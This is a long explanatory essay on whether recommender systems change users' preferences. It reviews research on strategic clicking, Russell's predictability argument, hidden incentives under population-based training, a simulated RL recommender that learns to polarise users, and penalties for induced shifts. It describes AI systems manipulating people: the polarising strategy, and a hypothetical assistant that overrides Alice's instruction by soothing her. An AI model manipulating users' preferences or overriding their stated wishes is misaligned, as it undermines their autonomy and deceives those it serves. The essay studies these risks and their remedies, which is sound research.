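Despite these failures, clicks remain useful evidence. They cost almost nothing to collect, they arrive within seconds, and nearly everyone who uses a service supplies them. A new video can gather thousands of clicks before anyone could write a survey about it. The objections above also hardly apply to many routine choices, such as shopping for a bicycle pump. Someone who searches for pumps, compares three and opens the page for one of them probably wants a pump.

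Rankings based on behaviour can also benefit people. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) summarises a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, which compared personalised rankings with a list that showed everyone the bestsellers first. Personalisation substantially increased consumer surplus, the value buyers get from a purchase beyond its price, although some buyers gained much more than others. But economists usually estimate consumer surplus from people's choices, so such results tend to depend on the assumption of revealed preference and cannot independently test it.

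Surveys also have serious problems, beginning with non-response. Suppose a platform asks 100,000 viewers about a video that 20% of them disliked. If 3% of those who disliked it answer, but only 1% of the others do, the platform receives 600 replies from people who disliked the video and 800 from everyone else. It would appear that 43% of viewers disliked the video, more than twice the true figure. Surveying more viewers would not help, because the two groups would still respond at different rates.

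People who do answer surveys may give the answer they think they should. A viewer who says she wants more documentaries but never watches any may have been trying to sound serious, or she may have meant it and been too tired every evening to watch one. Her answer and her viewing history fit both explanations. As Milli and colleagues acknowledge, economists have traditionally trusted behaviour over surveys because what people say often fails to predict what they do.

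Few critics of engagement ranking want to abandon clicks. Many platforms, including Meta, already survey a small number of users about particular posts and train a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms, who agreed that using these predictions in ranking can make people more likely to keep using a service. Most rankings still rely mainly on engagement, partly because models have difficulty learning from so few survey answers, and partly because companies that sell advertising earn more when people stay longer.

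## What counts as a change in preference

A platform that misinterprets clicks shows people the wrong things, but it may not change their tastes. A more serious criticism is that recommendations change what people want. Testing that claim requires a narrower definition of preference than the everyday one.

A preference is how a person ranks a fixed set of options, given fixed information. A preference shift is a change in that ranking over time while the options and information stay the same. If a man ranks tea above coffee in January and coffee above tea in June, and has learned nothing new about either, his preference has shifted. In the online forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, zdgroff (2021) made the same distinction, asking whether algorithms change what people want when their environment and information stay constant.

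Many researchers use "preference" more loosely. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, complain that the word sometimes also covers moods and beliefs. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, deliberately combine preferences, beliefs and emotions into one "cognitive state". That suits a general theory of influence, but it is too broad for testing whether a feed changed someone's tastes. Moods pass on their own, and a correction may help someone with a false belief but not someone who simply likes something new.

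### Changes that resemble a preference shift

People can only choose from what a system shows them. If a feed replaces half its cooking videos with sailing videos, its users will watch more sailing even if nobody's tastes have changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment in which engagement rose after a campaign on a platform. The mix of recommendations had also changed, across 38 categories of content, so the rise alone doesn't show that people formed new tastes or habits. The researchers concluded that the recommender had apparently learned from people's responses and matched content to them better. Habit alone would have led people to repeat what they already watched.

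Habit can change behaviour without changing preferences. A man may read the same newspaper every morning because its app is the easiest to reach on his phone, and be just as happy with another if someone rearranged his apps. But habits can also become preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews experiments in which people valued an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain.

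Moods and boredom produce changes that soon reverse. After nine cat videos, most people would rather watch something else, but the next day they like cat videos as much as ever. Choices also depend on when people make them. Someone may plan on Monday to watch a documentary on Saturday, then put on a comedy when Saturday comes. If she does this every week, her preferences follow a stable pattern, even though they look inconsistent.

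Changes in factual beliefs are harder to separate from changes in preference. Suppose a voter comes to support a charge for driving into the city because she now believes it would reduce traffic. She may value clear roads and cheap driving as much as before. In a reply to zdgroff, Ozzie Gooen objected that the line between preferences and information is thin, and asked which side disagreements about abortion would fall on. Such disagreements do mix facts with values. A researcher can still partly separate the two by asking a conditional question, such as whether the voter would support the charge if it reduced traffic by 10%. If her answer hasn't changed but her overall support has, a change in her beliefs probably explains the difference.

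### Clicking to train the system

People sometimes click to influence what a system shows them later. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested this with a music player they built. Participants listened to songs in two five-minute sessions. The researchers drew everyone's songs at random from the same pool and varied only what they told people about the algorithm. Before the second session, some participants read that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, others that it would give more weight to listening time, and the rest read neither. Separately, half of the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, while the other half believed the study was about the tastes of the general population.

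The 657 people in the final sample liked or disliked an average of 11.7 songs if they believed that the buttons mattered most, and 6.4 if they believed that listening time did. Differences in taste can't explain this gap, because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random.

Telling people that an algorithm tracks the like button comes close to asking them to press it, so this comparison alone is fairly weak evidence that they acted strategically. The comparison between participants who expected recommendations and those who didn't is more convincing. Those who expected them pressed like or dislike 3.6 more times, skipped three more songs within five seconds and spent less time on each song, although nobody had asked them to. They seem to have given up some listening to show the algorithm what they liked.

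In a survey afterwards, about 47% of participants described similar behaviour on ordinary apps. The figure is rough because the researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers, and its totals varied widely between runs. One participant had given a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated to get more punk. Another withheld likes from songs they enjoyed to avoid a feed full of similar artists.

If likes rise after a platform changes its ranking, people may be enjoying the new recommendations less and trying harder to correct them. This complicates any comparison between algorithms.

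### Four test cases

Suppose a listener plays only pop until her music service starts adding a few jazz tracks each week, and after a year she prefers jazz. Her preference seems to have changed, but she may instead have discovered a taste she already had. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) models a consumer whose true tastes never change but who has to learn them by experience. The consumer's enjoyment of anything she tries depends on her true tastes plus random noise, and she estimates those tastes from everything she has tried. If this model describes the listener, her true tastes favored jazz all along and her early ranking was a mistake.

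*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes this kind of learning from genuine change, in which a person's preferences become different but no better informed. The music service could tell which had happened by having her listen to the same ten recordings in full in January and again in December. If her tastes are fixed, she should enjoy them about equally both times, and only her guesses about unfamiliar jazz should improve. If she enjoys them much more in December, her tastes have changed, even if the reason is that she learned to follow an improvisation. One could call that skill information, but if every newly acquired pleasure counted as information, no taste could ever change.

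In an example from zdgroff, YouTube introduces a viewer to a channel she had never come across, and she watches everything on it. If she would have liked it just as much a year earlier, the recommendation gave her information without changing her preferences. Researchers can't go back and test her a year earlier, but they can show the channel to similar people who don't know it and see whether they like it as much.

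Recommendations can also keep people from discovering what they enjoy. Suppose a listener expects a pop track to give her 5 units of enjoyment and a jazz track 1, when each would really give her 3. A playlist with one of each gives her the 6 units she expected in total, so she has no reason to revise either estimate. The jazz track alone would have given her more than she expected. Della Lena and colleagues prove that a provider who knows a consumer's errors can choose combinations that preserve them. A preference that has been stable for years may therefore still rest on a mistaken estimate.

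Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, imagines a person whose friend is being tested for a serious illness. She spends two weeks reading everything about it and watching explainer videos, and then the results are reassuring. Her feeds may keep showing her the illness afterwards. Her ranking of topics changed because her circumstances did, which isn't a change in preference. A month earlier, she could have said that she would rather read about football than about the illness unless a friend might have it, and that would have remained true throughout.

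A user who learns to ignore advertisements clicks on fewer of them, but may still rank products such as shoes and holidays as she did before. She has learned where advertisements appear and that few of them interest her. Her preferences would have changed only if she ranked the products differently while knowing the same facts about them.

### Which shifts are objectionable

Few people would object to the jazz listener's new taste, even if the recommendations caused it. Other shifts seem sinister, and researchers have proposed several standards for telling the two kinds apart.

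One is to judge recommendations by the preferences a person had at the start. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, a paper that tests its methods on simulated users, measure the distance between a person's present tastes and a benchmark as

D = Σ (value of the chosen item under present tastes − its value under benchmark tastes)

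where the sum runs over all the items the person chose. For example, if she chose ten items that she values at 8 each, and would have valued them at 3 each with her initial tastes, D is 50. A large D marks a shift for closer examination.

Judging a system by people's initial preferences is a problem because people often have good reasons to outgrow them. Carroll and colleagues (2024) give the hypothetical example of Charlie, who at first approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. A therapy chatbot that served his initial preferences would encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Initial preferences may also be mistaken, like the low opinion of jazz that the playlist preserved.

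The same formula works with a different benchmark, the preferences the person would have had without the system. This allows for growing up and changing one's mind. The 2022 paper's ideal is a person who can look through all the available content herself. Its practical substitute is a person who gets random recommendations, which is a poor one because few people would keep using a random feed. Even a perfect estimate would leave a deeper problem, since a taste isn't good just because no recommender influenced it. A boy might have picked up his neighbours' contempt for foreigners if his feed hadn't introduced him to foreign music, yet by this benchmark the feed's influence would count as wrong.

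Ashton and Franklin argue that both benchmarks leave out whether the person welcomes the change. They propose asking people about their meta-preferences, or preferences about their own preferences. Someone with a guilty pleasure, for example, enjoys a film but wishes he didn't. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, so he would welcome a recommender that gave him the taste. People also care how their tastes change. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who sometimes ignore recommendations on purpose to protect their existing preferences.

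But a system that changes someone's preferences can also cause them to approve of the change, as Ashton and Franklin concede. In an example from the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, Alice tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, so it soothes her worries about her health instead. She ends up eating badly and is content with what it did. Asking for her approval beforehand would protect her from this, but it would also block changes that she objects to now and might later be glad of.

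The paper also considers a stricter rule, which allows influence only if the result is no worse than if the system did nothing, judged by any of the preferences the person might come to have. In many cases, only doing nothing meets this rule. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) warns that if a system has to guess what people would approve of on reflection, a bad guess can itself undermine their autonomy.

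The remaining standard concerns the method of influence. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) cites the philosopher Ben Colburn's view that subliminal or unconscious ways of changing preferences are wrong because they interfere with autonomy. On this view, a film review that persuades by argument would be acceptable, but a logo that flashes by too fast to notice would not. However, people acquire most of their tastes without much judgement. Hardly anyone reasons their way into liking coffee or jazz; they get used to it. Kanwal and Tran point to Aristotle's argument that moral education should shape desire through habituation, which is roughly what parents and schools still do. Objecting to all influence that bypasses judgement would therefore mean objecting to much of a good upbringing. Objecting to only some of it requires a further test. The obvious candidate is whether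 the person would accept the influence on learning of it, but this is the endorsement standard again and has the same weakness.

Comparing a person's preferences before and after a change can't settle whether the influence was desirable. In another example from the 2024 paper, Bob wants a system never to show him conspiracy theories, but if it shows him some, he will come to believe them and always want to see them. Carroll and colleagues note that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem desirable. If the system showed Bob jazz instead, for instance, most people would not object. This is surely partly because the conspiracy theories leave him with false beliefs, and jazz would not. Judging a change in preference therefore depends partly on what the person has come to like and why.

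### What an experiment must hold fixed

To tell whether the system caused a shift in preference, we need to know what would have happened without it, although that comparison is a poor guide to whether the shift is bad. People's tastes change anyway as they get older and the news changes. An experiment therefore needs a comparison group, with people randomly assigned to different recommendations. zdgroff suggested exposing one group to a recommender and then placing both groups in the same environment, but acknowledged that this would not address differences in information. A convincing test must also hold several other things fixed.

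| Hold fixed | How to do it | Otherwise the cause might be |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Give both groups the same items in the same order, without a recommender | A changed menu |
| Information | Let everyone try each item in full, and ask separately about relevant facts | Discovery or changed beliefs |
| Effort | Make every option equally easy to choose, with no default | Habit |
| Timing | Wait some days after the last recommendation, and test both groups at the same time | Mood or boredom |
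| Consequences | Assure people, truthfully, that their answers won't affect later recommendations | Strategic clicking |
| Questions | Use the same wording for both groups, before and after | The effect of being asked |

Questions can shape the preferences they are meant to measure. In a classic experiment that Kanwal and Tran cite, people favoured a medical treatment more when they read about its survival rate than when they read about its mortality rate, although both described the same odds.

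To test the case of the jazz listener, researchers might recruit 2,000 people who mostly play pop and add jazz to the recommendations of a randomly chosen half for three months. Before the experiment, and again two weeks after it ends, everyone would hear the same two recordings in full, one pop and one jazz, and pick the one they prefer. If the share who pick jazz rose from 30% to 38% in the group with jazz recommendations and from 30% to 32% in the other, the recommendations would have shifted the preferences of a net 6% or so of the first group toward jazz. With a thousand people in each group, chance would rarely produce so large a difference. Counting jazz plays in people's own feeds during the three months would probably have shown a much larger difference, because only one group's feeds had the extra jazz.

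## The argument that maximising clicks makes people more predictable

The best-known argument that recommender systems change preferences comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In a passage of *Human Compatible* (2019) that zdgroff quotes, he writes that for an algorithm that maximises the probability of a click, "the solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable," rather than to look for items the person already likes. He writes that people with more extreme political views tend to click more predictably, and he lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. In his BBC Reith Lectures, according to Computing's *Social media*, he claimed that social media algorithms are already better than any dictator in history at changing what people take in.

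The argument needs four premises:

1. The system chooses items to maximise clicks.
2. The items it shows can change people's preferences.
3. People with some preferences click more than people with others.
4. The process that trains the system gives it credit for producing those preferences.

If all four hold, a capable enough system will tend to push people towards the preferences that bring the most clicks, even if nobody designed it to and it has no intentions. SamClarke pointed out in a comment on zdgroff's post that training keeps whichever model does best on its measure, and a model might do best because it changes people.

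### What "predictable" has to mean

Few large systems maximise clicks alone, but the argument applies to any recorded response that a system maximises. Experiments are needed to determine whether content can change preferences, and not just moods or beliefs.

Clicks rise when people have concentrated tastes that the system can serve, not simply when people are predictable. A person who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable but produces no clicks. Suppose Ann clicks on half of all political posts and half of all sport posts, while Ben clicks on 90% of political posts and 10% of sport posts. If shown equal numbers of each, both click half the time. If the system can choose what to show, it still gets 50% from Ann, but it can get 90% from Ben by showing him only political posts.

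By this reasoning, a model railway enthusiast is as good for the system as a political extremist, provided there are enough posts about model railways. Carroll and colleagues point out in their 2022 paper that some preferences are easier to satisfy because more content exists for them. Russell's claim about extremists is a separate empirical claim that the general argument doesn't establish.

### Two items and two steps

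Suppose a system shows someone two items in a row and can choose either X or Y as the first. X gets 0.5 expected clicks and doesn't change the person's preferences, so the next item also gets 0.5. Y gets 0.4, but it changes the person's preferences so that the next item gets 0.8.

A myopic system compares only the immediate clicks, 0.5 for X and 0.4 for Y, and shows X, for a total of 1.0 clicks. A planner, which has a long horizon, compares the totals of 1.0 and 1.2 and shows Y. It gives up 0.1 clicks now for 0.3 later, which is worthwhile if γ, the weight on the later response, is above one third. The planner chooses Y only because Y changes the person's preferences. If Y left them unchanged, its total would be 0.9 and the planner would show X.

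If Y's immediate clicks rise to 0.6, the myopic system shows Y too, and the person changes just as much as before. But the system has no incentive to change anyone. It would have shown Y even if Y had no effect on preferences. An observer who saw only the recommendations and how the person changed could not tell the myopic system from the planner.

### The simpler explanation

In a 2021 reply to zdgroff, the commenter reallyeli suggested that if people already click on extreme political content, a click-maximising system will show it to them for that reason alone. The content may then make them more extreme, and they may click on still more of it. This explanation requires only that extreme content is popular, so Russell's mechanism adds nothing to it.

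To test whether systems show extreme content because it makes people's views more predictable, reallyeli suggested imagining that it did not have this effect and asking whether training would still produce a system that showed as much of it. The commenter guessed that it would. Another suggestion was to offer an algorithm a choice between content that people are likely to click on and content that fewer would click on but that polarises those who do.

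zdgroff had a quantitative doubt as well. Changing someone probably takes many recommendations, and the clicks those recommendations win or lose directly should far outweigh any later gain in predictability. But the sums depend heavily on how long the person stays. Suppose it takes 50 items, each costing 0.1 clicks, to raise the chance of a click on every later item by one percentage point. The system loses 5 clicks and earns them back over the next 500 items, which a heavy user of a feed might get through in a few days. The harder part is noticing the gain. Training would have to pick out a one-point rise, days afterwards, from everything else that affects whether people click, and trace it to those 50 items.

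The simpler explanation is probably the better one for most extreme content on a feed that ranks posts by the immediate responses they get. That doesn't make the effects on people less worrying, but it does affect the choice of remedy, because removing an incentive to change people achieves nothing if the system never had that incentive.

### Myopic learners that act like planners

Russell's argument seems not to apply to a system that gets no credit for later clicks. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed that this depends on how engineers train the system. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean an algorithm's effect on its own future inputs, such as a recommender's effect on its users. An incentive to cause such a shift is hidden when the learner does not act on it.

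"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" uses a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which a learner plays against its own past self, to test whether the learner plans ahead. Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the present round, but cooperating adds 1 to the reward in the next. Constant cooperation averages 0 per round, and constant defection averages −0.5. A learner that plans ahead should therefore cooperate, while one that considers only the present round should defect. Ordinary learners with the discount factor γ set to 0, which makes them ignore future rewards, almost always defected, as intended.

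The researchers then added population-based training, in which many learners run side by side and copies of the best fifth regularly replace the worst fifth. Each learner was as myopic as before and received the same rewards, yet in large populations they often learned to cooperate. The replacement step compares learners by their latest reward, which by then includes the benefit of earlier cooperation, so selection favoured cooperation even though the individual learners ignored its later consequences.

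One algorithm, Q-learning, failed without any such selection. It keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action. With γ at 0, it still cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. It usually repeated its last move, so most of its rewards came from cooperating after cooperating, which earns 0, or defecting after defecting, which earns −0.5. This could make its estimate for cooperation about as high as its estimate for defection, although defection always earned more in the current round.

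Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender that predicted which type of article a user would click on. They assumed that seeing an article increases interest in its topic, and that people use the service more when it shows them what they like. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. This extra drift appeared only when the recommender was more than about 60% accurate, so less accurate recommenders seem unable to exploit the effect.

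The mix of users changed too, usually until a single type dominated. A platform can therefore end up with more predictable users because the unpredictable ones have left, even if nobody's preferences have changed. Comparing average click rates in January and December would not show whether preferences had changed or users had left.

A company that tests several sets of ranking weights and keeps the best one is doing something similar to population-based training. If one set changed people so that they clicked more by the end of the test, the company would adopt it without knowing why it did better. This selection is much cruder than in the simulation. As Krueger and colleagues explain, population-based training acts directly and repeatedly on the networks' parameters, while an experiment on ranking weights chooses among a few settings. The incentive is weak, but a ranker with a myopic formula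 can still be subject to it.

### A simulated recommender that polarises people

A system explicitly designed to plan ahead has a direct incentive to change users' preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call this problem user tampering. They say an algorithm exploits user tampering if it makes a recommendation that the same training would not have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. This definition formalises reallyeli's test.

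Their simulated recommender shows a user 30 political posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and gets one point per click. The strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the others. The researchers assumed that posts from the opposing side make a partisan more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a 75% chance. They based this loosely on a 2018 study by Christopher Bail and colleagues, in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation.

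A Q-learning algorithm found a three-phase strategy. For a left-wing user, it spent most of the first quarter on centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed the user's side. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing posts, which the user rarely clicked on. It then switched to left-wing posts, which the user clicked on more often than before. It did the reverse for right-wing users. The algorithm had no way to polarise the centrist user, and mostly showed them what they already liked.

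The popularity of extreme content can't explain the second phase, because each right-wing post shown to the strongly left-wing user loses 0.3 expected clicks. With 20 posts left, the system more than recovers that loss if the right-wing post raises the chance of a click on each of them by more than 1.5 percentage points. With only two left, the rise would have to exceed 15 points.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a simple rule that showed posts at random for the first third of the session and then showed only posts from the source with the best record. It earned about as many clicks as the polarising strategy, so a platform could have avoided that strategy and lost few clicks. Yet the algorithm returned to the polarising strategy whenever the researchers retrained it. Small gains from tampering may therefore be enough for a learning algorithm to adopt it once it has found them.

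The simulation had only three sources, a single rule for polarisation, and users who stayed for all 30 posts however many they disliked. A real system would have to find the effect among millions of items, and its users can close the app. The simulation shows that a standard algorithm will find such a strategy when one exists and is easy to learn, but it can't show that one exists on any actual platform. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that their model is far from an industrial one.

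In the master's thesis *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) considered the related danger of a recommender's owner who wants to change people's opinions. Sparr trained simulated recommenders with rewards designed to encourage manipulation, but cautions that the thesis doesn't prove that anyone does this now, or that existing methods would allow it.

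### How far ahead deployed systems look

A commenter on zdgroff's post noted that Facebook had experimented with reinforcement learning for its notifications before Russell's book appeared. YouTube had also described a recommender with a longer horizon by then. Papers from 2025 and 2026 report many more attempts, mostly with short horizons.

*RecoMind* (2025) is limited to effects within a session. It describes a live experiment with 40 million users of a video platform, which compared a reinforcement-learning policy with a greedy one that considered only a single step. The reinforcement-learning policy increased the number of videos watched by 8.85% and the number of "long watches" by 15.81%, though a long watch meant only ten seconds or more.

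*Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a system at Pinterest, where people save pictures and links called Pins, that predicts whether someone will return to a saved Pin within one day or seven. In a two-month experiment with about 12 million users in each group, clicks on revisited Pins rose by between 0.95% and 1.42%. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a later Pinterest system that rewards behaviour within a session that predicts continued use of the service. Pinterest has deployed it in the home feed, related Pins, search and notifications.

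Video platforms have also tried to value the relationship between a viewer and a creator. *A Long-term Value Prediction Framework In Video Ranking* (2026) adds a prediction of long-term value to an existing short-video ranker, using targets measured over days. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) has the longest horizon, applying reinforcement learning to the whole history between a user and an author. In a test on 20% of users of Kuaishou's short-video feed, average watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. The researchers considered even the retention gain highly significant at that scale.

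Russell's fourth premise therefore holds, at least in part, for some systems now in use. A system doesn't have to plan for this. If a saved recipe makes someone keener on cooking and she returns to it within the week, a model trained to predict returns learns to favour such recipes. The training label is the same whether the recipe changed her tastes or already suited them.

But the credit covers only what happens within the window and what the system can connect to a particular recommendation. Retention is hard to optimise directly because return visits are sparse, delayed and only partly attributable to earlier recommendations, according to the 2026 Pinterest paper. A gradual change in taste would be at least as hard to trace, which limits how well a system could learn to produce one. Large experiments can detect tiny average effects, as the Kuaishou result shows, but an average over millions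 of people doesn't identify which items affected which people. Higher retention also doesn't show whether people came back because the service became more useful or because their preferences changed.

### Forecasting a shift before it happens

Carroll and colleagues conceded in 2022 that the extent of undesirable and manipulative influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured". They proposed that platforms estimate it before deploying a new recommender, using records of how people behaved under earlier ones.

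The records contain people's choices but not their preferences, so the researchers assume that people choose an item more often the more they value it, with some randomness. They train a neural network to estimate a person's next preferences from their history. They then use the assumed rule to convert this estimate into a predicted choice from the next set of items, and adjust the network until the predictions fit the choices people made. The network thereby learns how preferences tend to change after different recommendations.

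A simulation forecasts the effect of a new recommender. The recommender picks a set of items for the modelled person, the simulation generates a choice and adds it to the history, and the process repeats. A second forecast follows the same steps with random recommendations, as a stand-in for how tastes would have changed without the system. The difference between the two forecasts is the shift in tastes to investigate.

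They tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could inspect. Each user's taste was a direction on a circle, and the closer an item lay to that direction, the more the user valued it. Users' tastes drifted towards those they expected the feed to satisfy. The researchers also made users choose less randomly when their tastes lay near certain directions, so that a recommender could score higher by shifting tastes towards them.

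They then compared myopic and long-horizon recommenders, with and without a penalty for shifting users' tastes. They scored the items each recommender chose in three ways: by users' tastes at the time, by their initial tastes, and by the tastes they would have had after random recommendations. Recommenders with the penalty were trained to maximise all three scores together. The table shows the average scores over simulated sessions.

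| Tastes used to value the chosen items | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes at the time (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Tastes after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the longer horizon raised engagement by almost a third. It also led users to choose items that, judged by their initial tastes, would on balance have been worth nothing to them. The myopic recommender pushed tastes in the same direction, but less strongly. The penalised long-horizon recommender had the highest sum, as expected, since it was trained to maximise that sum. The accompanying 30% fall in engagement, from 7.49 to 5.28, is more informative. Carroll and colleagues call this fall slight, but a company that considers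 a 0.02% gain in retention important would probably disagree.

Those results relied on direct access to the simulated users. A real platform would have only a learned model of its users, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recommenders trained on the model's forecasts. The true sums were 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it, while the model estimated 15.15 and 7.17. The model ranked the two recommenders correctly, but its estimate for the harmful one, trained without the penalty, was more than twice the true sum.

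The researchers deliberately built an environment in which reinforcement learning would gain by shifting preferences, and they warn that this isn't true of every real setting. Another serious weakness is that the method relies on an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices. It still worked reasonably well in tests where the rule was somewhat wrong. But real people also click out of anger or curiosity, and a model that counts every click as a sign of liking would misclassify a week of angry clicks as a change in preference.

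### Remedies and their costs

The obvious remedy is to keep systems myopic. This loses the benefits of a longer horizon, such as avoiding headlines that leave people fed up. Setting γ to 0 is also not enough to guarantee myopia, as the experiments with population-based training showed. Krueger and colleagues tried moving the learners between separate groups of users, so that no learner would benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the news simulation.

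Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, let a system plan but have it maximise only the part of its effect on reward that does not pass through "delicate" parts of the world. They call a part delicate if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it, and they count preferences as an example. To calculate this effect, the system estimates later clicks as if preferences had developed as they would have after some default action.

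They illustrate the idea with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path, and the agent could push him into the river. Under the restricted objective, the agent takes the long way round because it isn't rewarded for clearing the path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. A recommender with this kind of objective would respond to users' new tastes but have no incentive to create them.

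In the two-step example, the restriction and the penalty lead to different choices. Suppose we measure the shift by how much Y raises later clicks, which is 0.3, and set the penalty at twice that, or 0.6.

| What the system maximises | Score of X | Score of Y at 0.4 clicks now | Score of Y at 0.6 clicks now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate clicks | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Total clicks | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
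| Total clicks, as if preferences had not changed | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Total clicks minus the penalty | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The restricted system does not show Y when only the change in the person makes Y worthwhile, but still shows it when Y is popular without that change. Farquhar and colleagues found the same limit when they applied their method to the news simulation. The method slowed the drift in preferences but did not stop it, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, even when the recommendations were random. It caused no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time.

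Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if preferences are what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning they are unlikely to change for the worse without a deliberate attempt to change them. The researchers suggest that political views may be fairly stable because people already face influences from many directions. They also say the method would fail if the content that most interests someone would also radicalise them.

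The calculation is also difficult, because a platform has to estimate what people's preferences would have been if it had acted differently, and beyond a single step no experiment can determine this without further assumptions. The easy alternative is to freeze a model of each person's present preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that someone who later became interested in politics on her own would keep getting recommendations for her old interests.

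A penalty can deter the popular version of Y because it lowers the score for the change itself. It will also deter changes that people would welcome, such as a new love of jazz, unless the platform has listed them as safe. Somebody also has to decide how large the penalty should be. If it were equal to the shift instead of twice the shift, the popular version of Y would score 1.1 and win.

In 2026 Kanwal and Tran proposed limiting shifts in people's preferences instead of penalising them. Under their principle of bounded influence, a platform would compare each person's expected preferences with a baseline, and cap both the size of any single shift and the total over a period. A music service could then introduce someone to jazz over a year, but not transform her tastes in a week. The cap still depends on a baseline that nobody can observe, and Kanwal and Tran accept that the right one varies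 with a person's culture and stage of life.

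## How tastes can drift when no system aims to change them

*Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) warned that even a myopic system, with no incentive to change anyone, can systematically shift what people prefer. The feedback loop alone is enough, because people's clicks decide what they see next, and what they see affects what they click on.

Three things can change as the loop repeats. The system's estimate of a person's tastes can narrow, so that it shows her less of what she would enjoy even though her tastes haven't changed. Her tastes can also change. And the people who make posts, songs and videos can change what they make, which alters her feed even if her tastes and the system's estimate stay the same. These changes are hard to tell apart from the log alone.

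### Two topics and ten showings

Suppose we measure a user's liking for a topic by her chance of clicking on a post about it, which is 0.55 for cooking and 0.45 for gardening. The system predicts both figures correctly and always shows the topic with the higher one. If each showing raises her liking for the topic shown by 0.02, cooking stays ahead and reaches 0.75 after ten showings. If each showing lowers it by 0.02, cooking falls level with gardening at 0.45 after five showings, and the system begins to alternate between them.

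The table compares this system with one that ignores her tastes and alternates from the start.

| Effect of each showing | How the system chooses | Cooking after ten showings | Gardening after ten showings | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.02 | Shows the favourite | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| +0.02 | Alternates | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| −0.02 | Shows the favourite | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| −0.02 | Alternates | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 |

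Alternation leaves the gap at its original 0.10 whether exposure raises or lowers liking. Showing the favourite triples the gap if exposure raises liking and nearly closes it if exposure lowers liking. The same ranking rule can therefore concentrate a person's tastes or even them out.

If exposure raises liking, the loop can also make a wrong prediction come true. If a system wrongly predicted that she preferred gardening and showed it to her six times, her liking for it would rise to 0.57. She would then prefer gardening, and anyone who checked the prediction would find it correct.

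In this example, "liking" means only the chance of clicking, which is not a preference in the strict sense. Preference is defined just as loosely in most of the models below.

### An estimate that narrows while tastes stay fixed

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated communities of 100 users whose tastes could not change. At each step, ten new items appeared and every user picked one item, based on how much they expected to value it and how high it was in the recommended list. A user would pick the tenth item over the first only if it seemed more than six times as valuable.

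The recommenders then learned from these picks as if position had played no part. To measure the effect, the researchers paired each user with the one the system rated most similar, then divided the number of items both had picked by the number at least one had picked. Two users who pick ten items each and share five of them score 5/15, or 0.33. Similar users' picks should overlap somewhat, so the researchers compared each score with the overlap under an ideal recommender that had access to everyone's true tastes.

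When a recommender trained only once, users became slightly too alike and then returned to the ideal level of similarity. When it retrained at every step, the excess similarity kept growing without a matching gain in the value users got, under every method except random recommendation. Users whose behaviour converged most with their neighbours' also tended to get less value from the system.

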